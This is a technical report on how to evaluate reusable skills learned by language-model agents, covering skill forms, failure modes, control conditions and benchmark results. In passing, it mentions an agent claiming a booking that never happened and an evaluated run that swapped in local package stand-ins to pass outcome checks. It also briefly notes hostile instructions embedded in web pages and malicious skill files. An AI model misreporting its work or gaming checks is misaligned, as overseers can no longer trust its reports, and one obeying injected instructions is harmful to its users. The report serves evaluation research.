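# Testing whether skills learned by language-model agents survive new interfaces, perturbed inputs and combination

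## What a learned skill is and how its reuse can fail

An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, calling tools and reading the results. By default it keeps nothing from one task to the next. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a coding agent that has fixed the same kind of bug a hundred times and still treats the next one as new. Since about 2023 researchers have tried to solve this problem by giving agents skills. A skill is a reusable procedure for a recurring kind of task. It may be text, code, a folder containing both, or behaviour trained into the model's weights. A skill is developed from past tasks and then used on others, where the software may differ, the inputs may contain errors and the agent may be using other skills too. Under these conditions the skill may not help, and it can do harm.

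### A running example

Suppose a user asks an agent to count the open issues (bug reports and requests) of a software project on GitHub. GitHub's web service splits a long list into pages. According to GitHub's *About pagination*, a `per_page` parameter sets how many items a page holds, and a header on the reply gives the addresses of the next and last pages. At two items per page, the list for the documentation's sample project has 7,715 pages.

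The model produces only text, so it reaches the service through a tool call, in which it writes the name of a tool and the arguments, such as a web request for page 1 with 25 items. The harness, the program around the model (Claude Code, for example), carries out the call and adds the reply to the model's input. The model then writes another call or a final answer. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and model together. The agent's interface is what it has to read and write to act, including tool names, argument formats, web pages and menus.

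A trajectory is the complete record of one attempt, including every call, reply and piece of reasoning. Anthropic distinguishes it from the outcome, which is the state the attempt leaves behind. An agent can say it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. Similarly, it can report "25 open issues" after reading only one of many pages.

That mistake is common. In *Agents Don't Paginate*, Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026) studied session logs from a public middleware that connects agents to tools, and found no case of an agent asking for the second chunk of an overlong reply. Those were truncated tool replies, not lists of issues, but the habit is much the same. A skill for fetching every page is therefore useful, and *SkillEvolBench* (2026) includes one among its skill families, for cases where a service returns numbered pages and the user needs all the records.

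### The forms a skill takes

Skills were first stored as code. In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write small programs to act in the game Minecraft, and added each program to a library once a second GPT-4 instance judged that it had worked. The library indexes each program by a numerical summary of its description, and the agent retrieves the five closest matches for a new task. In *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks*, Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to websites with a system called Agent Skill Induction. After an apparently successful task, a model rewrites the agent's clicks and keystrokes as Python functions, and the functions that pass a check become actions the agent can take. Written as code, the pagination skill would be a function with a loop.

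A skill can also be a written workflow. In *Agent Workflow Memory*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) had a model turn trajectories into short texts, each describing a goal and listing the steps to reach it. They prompted the model to replace specific values with placeholders, so "dry cat food" becomes "{product-name}". The text is added to the agent's memory, and because a model interprets it rather than executing it literally, the workflow can still succeed if the text contains a mistake. For example, *Reflective Context Learning* (2026) contains a playbook for agents with this pagination rule: `while True: page = api(page_index=i); if not page: break`. Run literally, that line would request the same page forever because nothing increases `i`, but a capable model that treats it as advice will add the missing step.

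Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* introduced a format for storing a skill as a folder in October 2025, and the company published it as an open standard that December. The Agent Skills *Specification* requires the folder to contain a file named SKILL.md, which opens with a name and a description of at most 1,024 characters, followed by instructions. The folder may also contain scripts and reference documents. The harness loads a skill in stages. At startup, the model's context contains only the name and description of each installed skill, which take about 100 tokens (word fragments) per skill. The instructions enter the context when the model activates the skill, and the other files are loaded as needed.

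The last form of skill is stored in the model's weights, with no separate file. Early systems such as AgentTuning and FireAct, which Jiang and colleagues describe, trained models on recorded trajectories to achieve this. Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL0*, start training with the skill files in context and remove them in stages. At regular intervals they measure success on matched tasks with and without each file, keep the files that still help, and lower the number allowed until none remain. They argue that a model following instructions in its prompt is executing a skill but has not learned it. Transferring a skill into the weights can fail when developers collect responses written with the skill in context and then train on them with the skill removed. *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026) explains that this training rewards the model for citing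 guidance it cannot see.

### Four parts

Jiang and colleagues define a skill as a tuple of four parts, S = (C, π, T, R).

| Part | What it does | In the pagination skill |
|---|---|---|
| Condition for use, C | Maps the current observation and goal to yes or no | Results come in numbered pages and the user needs them all |
| Procedure, π | Maps the observation and the history so far to the next action, or to a call on another skill | Request the next page and add its items to the list |
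| Stopping rule, T | Maps observation, history and goal to yes or no | A page comes back empty |
| Callable interface, R | Gives a name, parameters and a return value | `fetch_all(url, per_page)`, which returns one list |

The first three parts come from reinforcement learning. In the options framework of Sutton and colleagues (1999), an option consists of a set of states in which it may start, a policy and a termination condition. A higher-level policy picks options implicitly. Jiang and colleagues added the callable interface because a language-model agent, or another skill, has to invoke a skill explicitly. An agent cannot match a skill to a situation if the skill has no starting condition, and the caller cannot tell when to resume if it has no termination condition. Without an interface, no program can call the skill. A skill with no procedure names a task but doesn't specify how to do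 it.

Unlike a skill, a tool is a single operation with a fixed interface, such as a web request that fetches one page. But Li (2026) notes in *Dynamic Agent Skills*, a survey of 124 papers, that the same Python function can be a tool in one system and a skill in another. It counts as a skill if the agent proposed it, revises it from experience and maintains it.

Real skills fit the definition loosely. A workflow in the style of Agent Workflow Memory has no call signature. A trained policy has neither a call signature nor a written condition, although Jiang and colleagues count it as a form of skill. In a SKILL.md folder, the condition is a sentence or two of prose that the model reinterprets on every task. The four parts are most useful as a list of places to look when reuse fails.

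### Where reuse breaks

Sometimes the agent never invokes the skill, which is a failure of the skill's condition for use. If a pagination skill is described as "counts GitHub issues", an agent will probably not use it when a user wants a full list of customers from some other service. Agents can also skip a skill that fits the task exactly. Wang, Gandhi and colleagues found that agents did not always use newly written functions on the very task that had produced them, so their check begins with scripted steps that call the functions. SKILL.md folders are loaded in stages, so an agent may also fail to open the file. In *Agent Skill Evolution*, by Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), a revised skill kept only about half of its effect on four agents' actions when they had to decide whether to open it. The outcome alone doesn't show whether the agent used the skill. A wrong count may mean that the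 procedure is bad or that the agent never read it, and the model may have reached a correct count without the skill.

In other cases the agent invokes the skill, but its steps no longer run. This is a failure of the procedure, and skills stored as code are the most prone to it. Agent Skill Induction learned a function called `sort_by_listings` on a simulated shop where the sorting options are in a drop-down menu. On the website of the retailer Target, sorting opens a sidebar, so the elements the function tries to click are missing. The agents often noticed the mismatch and rarely tried the function. Jiang and colleagues argue that instructions that describe intent stay usable for longer. For example, "fill in the departure field" can still work after a redesign that breaks a click on a numbered page element. The callable interface can also fail when the procedure is sound. When Wang, Gandhi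 and colleagues put functions that had already passed the check into the agent's memory without adding them to its list of actions, agents kept trying to call them and failing.

A skill can also run exactly as written and still fail because of what the agent reads. If the pagination loop stops at the first empty page and a server fault returns an empty page 3, the agent reports a partial count without an error. Hostile text can cause worse failures. Jiang and colleagues describe web pages and documents whose embedded instructions push an agent into misusing a sound skill. The malicious instructions can also be in the skill file itself. Security researchers found 1,184 malicious skills in one public registry.

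The remaining failure occurs when the conditions for two skills hold at once and the agent follows one when it needed the other. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) describes a case in AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated phone apps, where the agent had to add all of a user's friends and coworkers on the payment app Venmo. Its memory held one rule for finding people through the contact search and another for paging through every list, 20 items at a time. The agent followed the first rule and called the search once, at the default page size of five, so it got only five of the six friends and never added William Martinez. A run with no memory completed the same task. This is a single trial, but the mechanism is fairly clear. Jiang and colleagues report that current systems have no explicit policy for such conflicts and instead rank skills by similarity to the task or leave the choice to the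 model. Li adds that picking the right skill gets harder as a library grows, often from tens of skills upwards.

Skills that work correctly alone can also fail when run in sequence. For example, `fetch_all` might return a list of pages when the next skill expects a list of issues.

### Why success on the original task proves little

If the agent in the issue-count example learned its skill on a project with 60 open issues, listed 25 per page, four quite different procedures would have given the right answer. The table shows what each procedure returns on that project and in three later situations, each with a true count of 140.

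| Stored procedure | Original project (60) | Larger project (140) | Service that caps pages at 20 items (140) | Page 3 empty through a fault (140) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch until a page is empty | 60 | 140 | 140 | 50 |
| Fetch until a page is shorter than requested | 60 | 140 | 20 | 50 |
| Fetch pages 1, 2 and 3 | 60 | 75 | 60 | 50 |
| Answer "60" | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

All the procedures give the same result on the original project. The two memorised procedures fail on a larger project, but the one in the second row still appears general. It fails only when the service changes, because the new service returns 20 items when asked for 25 and the loop treats this as the end of the list. The procedure in the first row works with the new service but fails when it receives a faulty page. A skill can therefore handle one kind of change and still fail under another, so each kind needs its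 own test.

All the flawed procedures have counterparts in practice. The paging rule in the AppWorld case stops at a short page as well as at an empty one. *MIND-Skill* (2026) shows a skill, produced by a method called ACE, that stores the solution of one training task as a five-step recipe, with a trigger that nearly repeats the task's wording. The paper uses this example to promote a rival method, whose own version loops until a page is empty. Wang, Gandhi and colleagues had to guard against a stored answer in their check, which replays the original task with the new functions in place of the old clicks. The old trajectory ended by sending the user the correct answer, "2", so a replay that kept this step would have passed whether or not the functions worked. They cut every action after the last function call and made the agent finish the task again.

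New tasks can be too close to the old ones as well. WebArena, a widely used set of tasks on simulated websites, generates many of its tasks from templates, so a workflow learned from one task may solve only others from the same template. Wang, Mao and colleagues therefore ran Agent Workflow Memory again on a subset with one task per template. It still solved 33.2 per cent of the tasks, compared with 20.5 per cent for the same kind of agent without workflows. The websites were the same, so the comparison tests reuse on new tasks but not on new interfaces.

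## Setting up a fair comparison

To measure what a skill contributes, researchers need two copies of an agent that differ only in whether they have the skill. For learned skills, researchers can set some tasks aside for testing, let the agent learn from the rest, freeze the resulting skill library, and run the agent on the test tasks with and without the library.

### Learn, freeze and compare

For the pagination skill, the learning tasks might be counting issues in twenty GitHub projects. The test tasks might be counting issues in other projects and listing customers on other services. The tasks must be split before any learning, because a skill written from a test task may contain its answer. A random split can still leak when many tasks come from one template, as they do in WebArena, so keeping all tasks from a template on the same side is safer. When tasks are scarce, each can serve as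 a test task in a different round. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) uses groups of tasks called folds, and each test run receives only the skills prepared for its fold.

During acquisition, the agent attempts the learning tasks and writes or revises skills, which often produces several versions of the library. Picking the version that scores best on the evaluation tasks would tune the library to those tasks, even if no skill mentioned them. *Internalizing Agent Experience into Diffusion Model Weights via On-Policy Context Distillation* (2026) avoids this with a third set of tasks, used only to choose among the candidate libraries. The chosen library is then frozen before evaluation begins.

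In frozen deployment, the agent can use its skills but cannot change them. If it kept learning, its success on the fiftieth test task would depend partly on the first forty-nine and their order. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026), a review of how researchers evaluate skills, distinguishes between these two kinds of test. Testing a frozen library measures how useful one particular set of skills is. Testing an agent that learns as it goes measures how useful a learning procedure is, including the order of the tasks and the rules for admitting new skills. Tests of Agent Workflow Memory and Agent Skill Induction, in the versions that add skills during the test, measure the learning procedure. SkillEvolBench, covered in the next section, measures a fixed set of skills.

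Runs with and without the skill should use the same model, harness, tools and step limit. The date can also matter, because companies may update the models they host. For four of the six task sets in *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces*, the runs without skills were older than the runs with them, and the paper acknowledges that the model may have changed in between. The agent's other skills should stay installed in both conditions, as in *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026), which withholds only the skill under test.

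The result also depends on how the skill reaches the agent. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) runs every task with no skill, with relevant skills selected by a person, and with a full library from which the harness chooses. The difference between the first two conditions measures what the skills' content can contribute, and the difference between the last two measures how much of that the agent loses when the harness has to choose the skills.

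The average has to cover all the test tasks, because counting only the runs in which the agent opened the skill can make a useless skill appear to help. In Zhang's counterexample, the agent succeeds in half its attempts with or without the skill, but opens it only in attempts that are going to succeed, perhaps because only those get far enough for the skill to seem relevant. Success is then 100 per cent in the runs where the agent opened the skill and 50 per cent in independent runs without it, so the useless skill appears to add 50 percentage points. Averaging over all the tasks also captures any effect of the skill's name and description, which can change the agent's behaviour even if it never opens the file.

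### What each control rules out

The no-skill control rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that the model could already do the task. A capable model may page through a list correctly without help, in which case even a perfect pagination skill adds nothing.

Testing the agent with a human-written skill shows how much a skill could help on the chosen tasks. If the human-written skill raises the success rate and the learned one doesn't, the problem is probably the learning method. If neither raises it, the tasks may not need a skill, or the agent may be ignoring both.

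Another control is a skill that the model writes before it has attempted any task. This skill contains only what the model already knew, so comparing it with the learned skill shows whether writing down general knowledge is enough. Any model could write "fetch pages until one is empty", but it would have to use a particular service to discover that the service caps pages at 20 items. *Trace2Skill* (2026) reports that skills written from a model's own knowledge often miss critical practical pitfalls like this.

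The raw-trajectory control gives the agent records of earlier attempts instead of skills distilled from them. If the records work equally well, the experience was useful but the distilling added nothing. For this comparison to be fair, the records and skills must come from the same attempts. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) does this with cleaned-up records, comparing an agent with no experience, one given workflow notes from earlier runs, and one given a SKILL.md file distilled from those notes. Skills don't always perform better than records. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) tried retrieving snippets of old trajectories and concluded that such context can help with open-ended answers, while explicit skills suit tasks with stricter standards of correctness.

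All of these controls except the first add text to the model's input, and added text can change performance whatever its content. *SkillCenter* (Sha, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a placebo of three irrelevant skills of the same length as the real ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 87 per cent of 1,979 programming and data tasks with no skills, 83 per cent with three skills retrieved by keyword and 84 per cent with the placebo. The retrieved skills did no better than the placebo in any of the four models tested. But on tasks built around invented rules that only one skill explained, such as a made-up checksum, success was zero without that skill and between 72 and 100 per cent with it. The models answered in a single response, without tools, so the numbers may not carry over to agents.

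*Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (2026) concludes that a placebo, a control meant to have no effect, must come from an activity unrelated to the skill being tested. For a skill that taught a news style guide, the placebo was general advice on news writing that contained none of the graded rules. One model still followed the rule on the word "over" in 15 of 43 briefs with this placebo, compared with 1 without it.

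Skills can also raise an agent's success rate by using extra computation. Zhang describes a study in which Hajimiri and colleagues raised an ordinary web agent's limit from 10 steps to 15 and trimmed the page descriptions it read. In total success across four parts of WebArena and three models, that agent matched or beat three methods that add to an agent's knowledge during use, often with fewer tokens. The gain from adding such a method can still be real, since the extra computation is part of the method. But a claim that skills are an efficient way to improve an agent requires comparing them with using the same computation for more steps.

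### Skill gain and how much of it survives

Skill gain is the success rate with the skill minus the success rate without it, in percentage points. To test whether a skill survives a change, such as a new interface, researchers need this difference twice:

Original gain = success with skill, original − success without skill, original

Changed gain = success with skill, changed − success without skill, changed

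Share of gain retained = changed gain ÷ original gain

Suppose a skill raises success from 40 to 50 per cent on the original interface and from 30 to 33 per cent on a new one.

| | Without skill | With skill | Skill gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original interface | 40% | 50% | 10 points |
| New interface | 30% | 33% | 3 points |
| Fall | 10 points | 17 points | 7 points |

The skill's benefit falls from 10 points to 3, so it keeps 30 per cent. The agent with the skill fell by 17 points and the agent without it fell by 10, so 10 of the 17 points come from the harder setting. The other 7 are the part of the skill's benefit that didn't transfer. Someone who tested only the agent with the skill might blame the skill for the whole fall.

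The ratio is unreliable when the original gain is close to zero. Suppose there are 100 test tasks and the skill raises success from 40 to 41 in the original setting and from 30 to 33 in the new one. The share retained is 300 per cent. If one more of the original runs with the skill had failed, the original gain would be zero and the ratio would be undefined. With two more failures, it would be minus 300 per cent. The ratio is also misleading when both gains are negative. A skill that lowers success by 4 points in the original setting and 2 points in the new one has a ratio of 50 per cent, even though it does harm in both. Both gains should therefore always appear beside the ratio, and the ratio means little unless the original gain is clearly larger than the noise. A later section covers how many runs that takes.

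### SkillsBench, a paired benchmark

*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied the with-and-without comparison on a large scale. Its main comparison has no learning phase, because people wrote the skills. It measures the gap between the human-written control and the no-skill control.

The latest version has 87 tasks, chosen from 400 submitted by 142 contributors. They cover fields including software, energy, finance and science. Most would take a specialist at least an hour, and 28 would take more than four hours. Each task comes with written instructions, a reference solution, a verifier and an isolated software environment containing the data. The verifier is a script that checks the agent's output and returns pass or fail, with no model acting as judge. A task qualifies only if its reference solution passes every check. The instructions never specify which skill to use, so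 the agent has to find it.

Leakage is a danger here too, since a skill could contain the solution to its task. The rules ban file names, constants and expected outputs taken from the task, as well as exact command sequences that solve it. An auditing agent built on Claude checks each submission, and tasks that fail the audit are rejected.

Li and colleagues ran 18 combinations of model and harness on every task, three times with the skills and three times without, for 9,396 runs in total. The skills raised average success by 16.6 points, from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent. The gain ranged from 4.1 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 25.7 for GLM 5.1. In one task, which required finding flood-prone stations in river data, agents without a skill improvised thresholds and succeeded 1.9 per cent of the time. Agents succeeded 68.5 per cent of the time with a skill that named the statistical distribution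 the US Geological Survey uses for floods and explained how to fit it. On 13 tasks the skills lowered success, by up to 7.4 points. Some of those skills prescribed a heavy procedure where a simple one would have worked.

The benchmark also reports normalized gain, which divides the gain by the room for improvement. In the example above, the skill closes 10 of the 60 points available originally and 3 of 70 after the change, so it retains 26 per cent of its normalized gain, compared with 30 per cent of its raw gain. Li and colleagues warn that the measure can hide large differences. A rise from 90 to 95 per cent and a rise from 10 to 55 per cent both give a normalized gain of 0.5.

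The gain was 18.0 points on tasks supplied with one skill and 19.0 on those with two or three, but only 10.1 on those with four or more. Li and colleagues suggest that extra skills add overhead or give conflicting guidance. That is plausible, but the three groups contain different tasks, so the smaller gain may be due to some other feature of the tasks with many skills. A stronger test would vary the number of skills on the same task.

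The first version of the benchmark, with 84 tasks and seven combinations of model and harness, also tested skills that the models wrote for themselves. The agent had to write down relevant procedures before starting the task. This lowered success by 1.3 points on average across the five combinations tested, while human-written skills raised it by 16.2 points across all seven. The latest version uses one session to write the skills and a fresh session to solve the task. With this setup, success was 8.1 to 11.5 points below the no-skill control on the three combinations tested.

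An audit of individual runs makes that fall hard to interpret. In 10 of 12 audited runs on Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, the solving agent never listed, read or mentioned the skills, so their content cannot explain the outcome. In other runs the content did harm. One skill included an instruction to convert a 3D scan from millimetres, which made the computed mass wrong by a factor of a thousand. The human-written skill included a warning against that assumption. The clearest success was a case of leakage, because the model wrote the skill inside the graded environment and listed the page elements that the verifier would check. In both versions, the model wrote its skills before it had worked through any tasks, so the results leave open whether skills learned from experience help.

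*SkillsBench Review*, a critique of the first version, argues that the tasks cover only a narrow slice of professional work. Contributors were rewarded with co-authorship, which appeals mostly to academics, and scripted verifiers rule out tasks that call for judgement, such as deciding whether a non-compete clause is enforceable. The critique adds that the average gain may be an upper bound, because every task comes with a suitable skill, while in practice an agent has to find one. Contributors also wrote each skill together with its task. For example, a skill for comparing hedge-fund holdings included a script for the second and third quarters of 2025, the same quarters the task covered. The skill didn't contain the answer, but it fitted the task far better than one from a public registry would. The critique also notes that the largest gain in any field, 51.9 points in healthcare, came from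 two tasks. It proposes that one person write the task and another write the skill from a general description of the work.

The latest version of the paper concedes part of this, calling its setting optimistic because its skills average 10.1 out of 12 on a quality scale, while public skills average 6.2. It also says that authors must write skills independently of the benchmark's specifications, which is hard to reconcile with the critique's finding that task authors had submitted every skill file it examined. The admission rules probably raise the average gain further, since reviewers accept only tasks that are significantly easier with skills. Zhang interprets the result only as the effect of giving an agent a bundle made for its task. On that reading, the 16.6-point gain shows that good, well-matched instructions help a great deal, but not how much a typical skill helps.

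Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale*, instead started from about 500 public skills. They had one model generate about 1,000 tasks from the skills' contents and another score the results. This tests skills as people publish them, but it favors agents that have the skill. For example, one task is to repair an outdated script, and the scoring guide awards points for using the exact command recommended in the skill. An agent without the skill may lose those points even if its script works. However, the framework scores task completion separately from instruction-following, and the completion score is the better measure of whether a skill is useful.

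### How the skill is written

A learned skill can fail because the experience was poor or because the agent recorded it badly. Feng, Bijoy and colleagues studied the second possibility in *Break It Down, Pass It On* (2026) by varying how an agent turns its work into skills. They used 11 models and three benchmarks: 417 tasks in AppWorld, 300 office tasks and 92 data-science tasks.

One agent worked through each task and wrote a single skill from the whole trajectory. The other divided each task into subtasks and wrote a skill from each. Both agents stored skills either as text notes or as Python functions, used the same prompt to write them, and retrieved five at a time. The table gives average success and, in brackets, the gain over the same agent without skills.

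| Agent | No skills | Text skills | Code skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| One skill per task | 22.1% | 20.9% (−1.2) | 18.0% (−4.1) |
| One skill per subtask | 24.8% | 26.7% (+1.9) | 25.3% (+0.5) |

Skills learned from whole tasks lowered scores on average, and skills learned from subtasks raised them slightly. Text skills did better than code skills in both cases. The no-skill column matters because dividing up the work helps even without skills. With text skills, the two agents are 5.8 points apart, but they were already 2.7 points apart without any. Feng and colleagues also gave the subtask skills to the agent that works straight through, and it did better with them than with its own on every benchmark, so the benefit comes at least partly from the skills themselves.

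The effects behind these averages varied widely between models. In AppWorld, code skills from whole tasks cut the success rate of GPT-OSS-120B from 27.3 to 1.0 per cent, while text skills from whole tasks raised that of Qwen3-235B from 7.4 to 18.0 per cent. Each agent also added skills to its library as it worked through a stream of tasks, so the results describe a learning procedure rather than a fixed library. Reruns of four models with the tasks in a different order supported the same conclusions.

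To explain the pattern, Feng and colleagues propose a skill-utility score. It starts from the similarity in meaning between a skill's text and each of the N task descriptions, which an embedding model computes as a number. Writing c for the list of these similarities, the score has two factors:

Specificity = the probability that the skill's highest similarity to any task is at least the similarity between two random tasks

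Abstractness = exp(H(softmax(c / 0.1))) / N

Utility = specificity × abstractness

The softmax function turns the similarities into shares that add up to one, and the entropy H measures how evenly those shares are spread. The exponential of H is roughly the number of tasks the skill is relevant to. If a skill is equally relevant to 50 tasks out of 100 and irrelevant to the rest, its abstractness is 0.5. If it is also closer to its nearest task than 80 per cent of random pairs of tasks are to each other, its specificity is 0.8 and its utility is 0.4. A note on how to count one named project's issues would tend to score high on specificity and low on abstractness, while "Check your work carefully" would probably score low on specificity and high on abstractness. A pagination skill should score reasonably well on both.

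The agent succeeded more often on tasks for which it retrieved higher-utility skills. Between the lowest-utility and highest-utility groups of tasks, success rose from 14.0 to 24.5 per cent with whole-task skills and from 22.8 to 31.0 per cent with subtask skills. Across ten groups, the rank correlations between utility and success were 0.98 and 0.95. Averaging within groups removes most of the variation between individual tasks, so the utility score predicts success on a single task much less well than it predicts a group's average. An experiment by Feng and colleagues provides better evidence. They split a library at its median utility and reran the agent with each half, and the high-utility half gave higher success for both kinds of skill.

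The score is easy to compute because it requires only the skills and the task descriptions, with no new runs. But if a tester uses the descriptions of the test tasks to decide which skills to keep, information about those tasks leaks into the skill library. For a frozen comparison, the descriptions should come from the learning tasks or from a separate set.

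## Testing all three properties on one frozen library

*SkillEvolBench*, which Lei, Wan and colleagues published in May 2026, applies the frozen comparison to skills that agents learn from their own work. After the library is frozen, the agent attempts three harder kinds of task. In the first, nothing in the request points to the skill. The second has an easy but wrong solution, and the third needs several skills at once. Because the agent uses the same library for all three, the results show whether a skill that helps with one kind also helps with the others. When the models wrote their own skills, no model improved on all three.

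The benchmark has 180 tasks in six environments: code debugging, calls to web services, data processing, document conversion, research, and email and scheduling. Each environment contains five task families, each covering one recurring procedure, such as fetching every page of a list or resolving a merge conflict. Each family has six tasks with different roles, three for learning and three for testing. Lei and colleagues wrote new tasks rather than borrowing them from other benchmarks. They released them all, with 30 human-written starter skills, as the *SkillEvolBench Dataset*.

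### One family from first task to last

The pagination family belongs to the web-service environment and begins with a task much like the issue count.

| Role | Phase | Task | Added difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical | Learning | Export all users from a service with numbered pages | None |
| Enriched | Learning | Repair a program that reads a stream of events | Cursors replace page numbers, and page sizes vary |
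| Variant | Learning | Export orders while new ones arrive | The list changes during the export |
| Context shift | Test | Export a full catalogue | The agent has to discover that the results come in pages |
| Adversarial | Test | Fetch all monthly reports | The page count in the first reply is unreliable |
| Composition | Test | Merge order lists from two regions | The agent also has to retry failed requests and sort the result |

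A cursor is a marker, included in each reply, that the program sends back to get the next page. A skill that requests pages 1, 2 and 3 can't use a cursor, so the enriched task exposes a gap in what the agent learned from the canonical task.

The variant task breaks the simple loop in another way. Suppose a service lists the newest orders first, 25 to a page, and an order arrives just after the agent has fetched page 1. The new order pushes the 25th order into 26th place, so the agent reads that order again at the top of page 2 and never sees the new one. Lei and colleagues define the variant role as changing the surface form but not the procedure, but this task seems to need a better procedure.

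In the adversarial task, an agent can easily go wrong by trusting the total number of pages given in the first reply. If that reply gives six pages and there are eight, an agent that stops at page 6 will produce a file with no sign that anything is missing. A skill that fetches until a page is empty would get all eight pages, while one that reads the total and loops that many times would miss the last two, even though both would have passed the canonical task.

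The composition task lists two required skills, pagination and "retry and backoff", which comes from another family in the same environment. The agent must fetch two complete lists from services that sometimes fail, then merge and sort them.

### From attempts to a frozen library

The Skill Author, Lei and colleagues' name for a separate call to the agent's model, writes the skills. After an attempt, a fixed program cuts the agent's trajectory down to its first 8 and last 12 events, plus any that mention errors, skills or test results, up to about 8,000 tokens. The Skill Author receives this summary, the verifier's feedback and the family's existing skills. It can write a new skill, revise an old one or leave the library alone. Each call covers only one family, although the agent can read every skill in the environment.

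The Skill Author must write decision rules rather than general advice, and it may not give answers that fit only one task. It is also told that future tasks will contain traps, including inputs that make a wrong path look right. The feedback includes the results of individual checks as well as the verdict, which is more detail about their mistakes than most agents in ordinary use would get.

In the main self-written condition, a family starts with no skill. The Skill Author writes one after the canonical task and revises it only if the agent then fails the enriched or variant task. Another version calls the Skill Author after every learning attempt. In other conditions, each family starts with a human-written skill, either fixed or open to revision. These starter skills cover the canonical task but deliberately leave gaps for the agent to discover.

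In each environment, the agent finishes all 15 learning tasks before the library freezes, then attempts the 15 test tasks. Each environment starts with a fresh library, so the benchmark doesn't test whether something learned from code debugging helps with email.

After the freeze, the agent also repeats the learning tasks with the finished library. This phase, called replay, shows whether the library helps with the tasks that produced it. A gain on replay is not evidence of transfer, but if there is no gain, either the skills are poor or the agent isn't using them. Agents without skills have no replay phase, so Lei and colleagues compare replay with those agents' original attempts at the same tasks.

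### How the verifier scores an attempt

Each task has outcome checks and process checks. The outcome checks run public tests for the basic requirements and hidden tests for edge cases. The process checks search the trajectory and the finished files for bad methods, such as hard-coded constants, suppressed errors and skipped validation. The verifier turns the results of these checks into an overall score and a pass-or-fail verdict, and the success rates count only passes.

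*SKILLEVOREG* (Nie, Zhu et al., 2026) describes two runs that show why outcome checks and process checks both matter. The task was to repair a conflict between package versions in a web app. Both runs passed all seven outcome checks, but one had replaced the published packages with local stand-ins, so it failed two of its five process checks and scored 0.8 instead of 1.

The pass mark is strict. In one set of runs by Nie and colleagues, agents earned an average of 83 per cent of the available credit on the test tasks, but only 32 per cent of attempts passed. Even if every pass earned full marks, the failed attempts averaged about three quarters of the credit. Many failures were therefore near misses, and a small change in an agent's behaviour can change whether an attempt passes.

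### What the three test roles measure

The context-shift role tests whether the agent notices that it needs a skill. One such task asks the agent to finish the webhook work in a code repository (a webhook is an automatic message from one program to another), but the agent must first diagnose an existing fault that the request doesn't mention. Of the four parts of a skill, this mainly tests the condition for use. The tools and formats needn't change, so success doesn't show that the skill would still work with a new interface.

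The benchmark changes interfaces mostly during learning, as in the cursor task. The dependency-conflict family is another example. It starts with a Python project, moves to a React front end with JavaScript packages, and then to Poetry, a different Python package manager. Because the Skill Author can revise the skill after each failure, the library can cover all of these by the end without ever having to work with an unfamiliar interface. A few test tasks involve a changed service, such as exporting users while the data fields are being renamed or moved, but their results aren't reported separately.

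"Adversarial" is also a misleading name, because each family has one fixed shortcut task, whereas an adversarial test in security research usually involves a search for the inputs that do the most damage. Each shortcut task is built so that an easy but wrong solution passes superficial checks. In one, the agent must analyze temperature readings with gaps in the data. Filling the gaps with zeros removes the missing values and lets the program run, but it lowers the average. In another, a service rejects requests because the agent's access token has expired. The agent should get a new token, but it is easier to keep retrying.

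A shortcut task is also not a perturbation, because it has no matching version without the trap. A low success rate could be due to the trap or to the difficulty of the task, and a high rate could mean that the task was easy. The rates that Lei and colleagues report for agents without skills average 43.7 per cent on the shortcut tasks and 40.1 per cent on the learning tasks. The shortcut tasks were, if anything, slightly easier, so the skill gain on them is more informative than the success rate.

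Each composition task in the code, web-service and data environments lists two or three required skills. The tasks test whether the agent can complete the whole job but not whether it can carry out each part separately, so a failure may have nothing to do with combining the skills.

### Results for ten models

Lei and colleagues tested four Claude models in Claude Code, three GPT models in Codex CLI and three Gemini models in Gemini CLI. Each model ran in only one harness, so the results can't separate the effect of the harness from that of the model. The table shows the percentage-point change in success when agents used self-written skills that the Skill Author revised after failures.

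| Model | Replay | Context shift | Shortcut | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +10.0 | −6.7 | 0.0 | −10.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −2.2 | −6.7 | 0.0 | +3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.9 | +6.7 | −10.0 | +6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −6.7 | +6.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | +1.1 | −3.3 | +3.3 | −6.7 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | +4.4 | +3.3 | −6.7 | −6.7 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | −1.1 | −3.3 | −10.0 | +6.7 |
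| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +13.3 | −3.3 | −10.0 | +3.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +3.3 | +6.7 | −13.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.2 | −6.7 | 0.0 | −13.3 |
| Average | +4.0 | −1.3 | −5.3 | −1.0 |

On average, the skills improved results on the tasks they came from and slightly worsened results on new ones. The clearest example is Claude Opus 4.6, which solved 44 of the 90 learning tasks with its finished library and 35 without skills. On the 30 composition tasks, it solved 6 with the library and 9 without skills.

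Each test role has only 30 tasks, so one task is worth 3.3 points and most single entries in the table could easily be noise. The shortcut column is more consistent than the others, with six models doing worse with skills, three the same and one better. The Skill Author had explicit instructions to guard against tempting wrong answers, so a missing warning doesn't explain the drop. Perhaps an agent with a written procedure follows it in cases where an agent without one would look harder at the data. That would fit the failures, but the experiment doesn't test it.

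Averaging over the ten models gives the following success rates on all 90 test tasks.

| Condition | Success | Change from no skill |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | 34.7% | |
| Records of earlier attempts | 37.6% | +2.9 |
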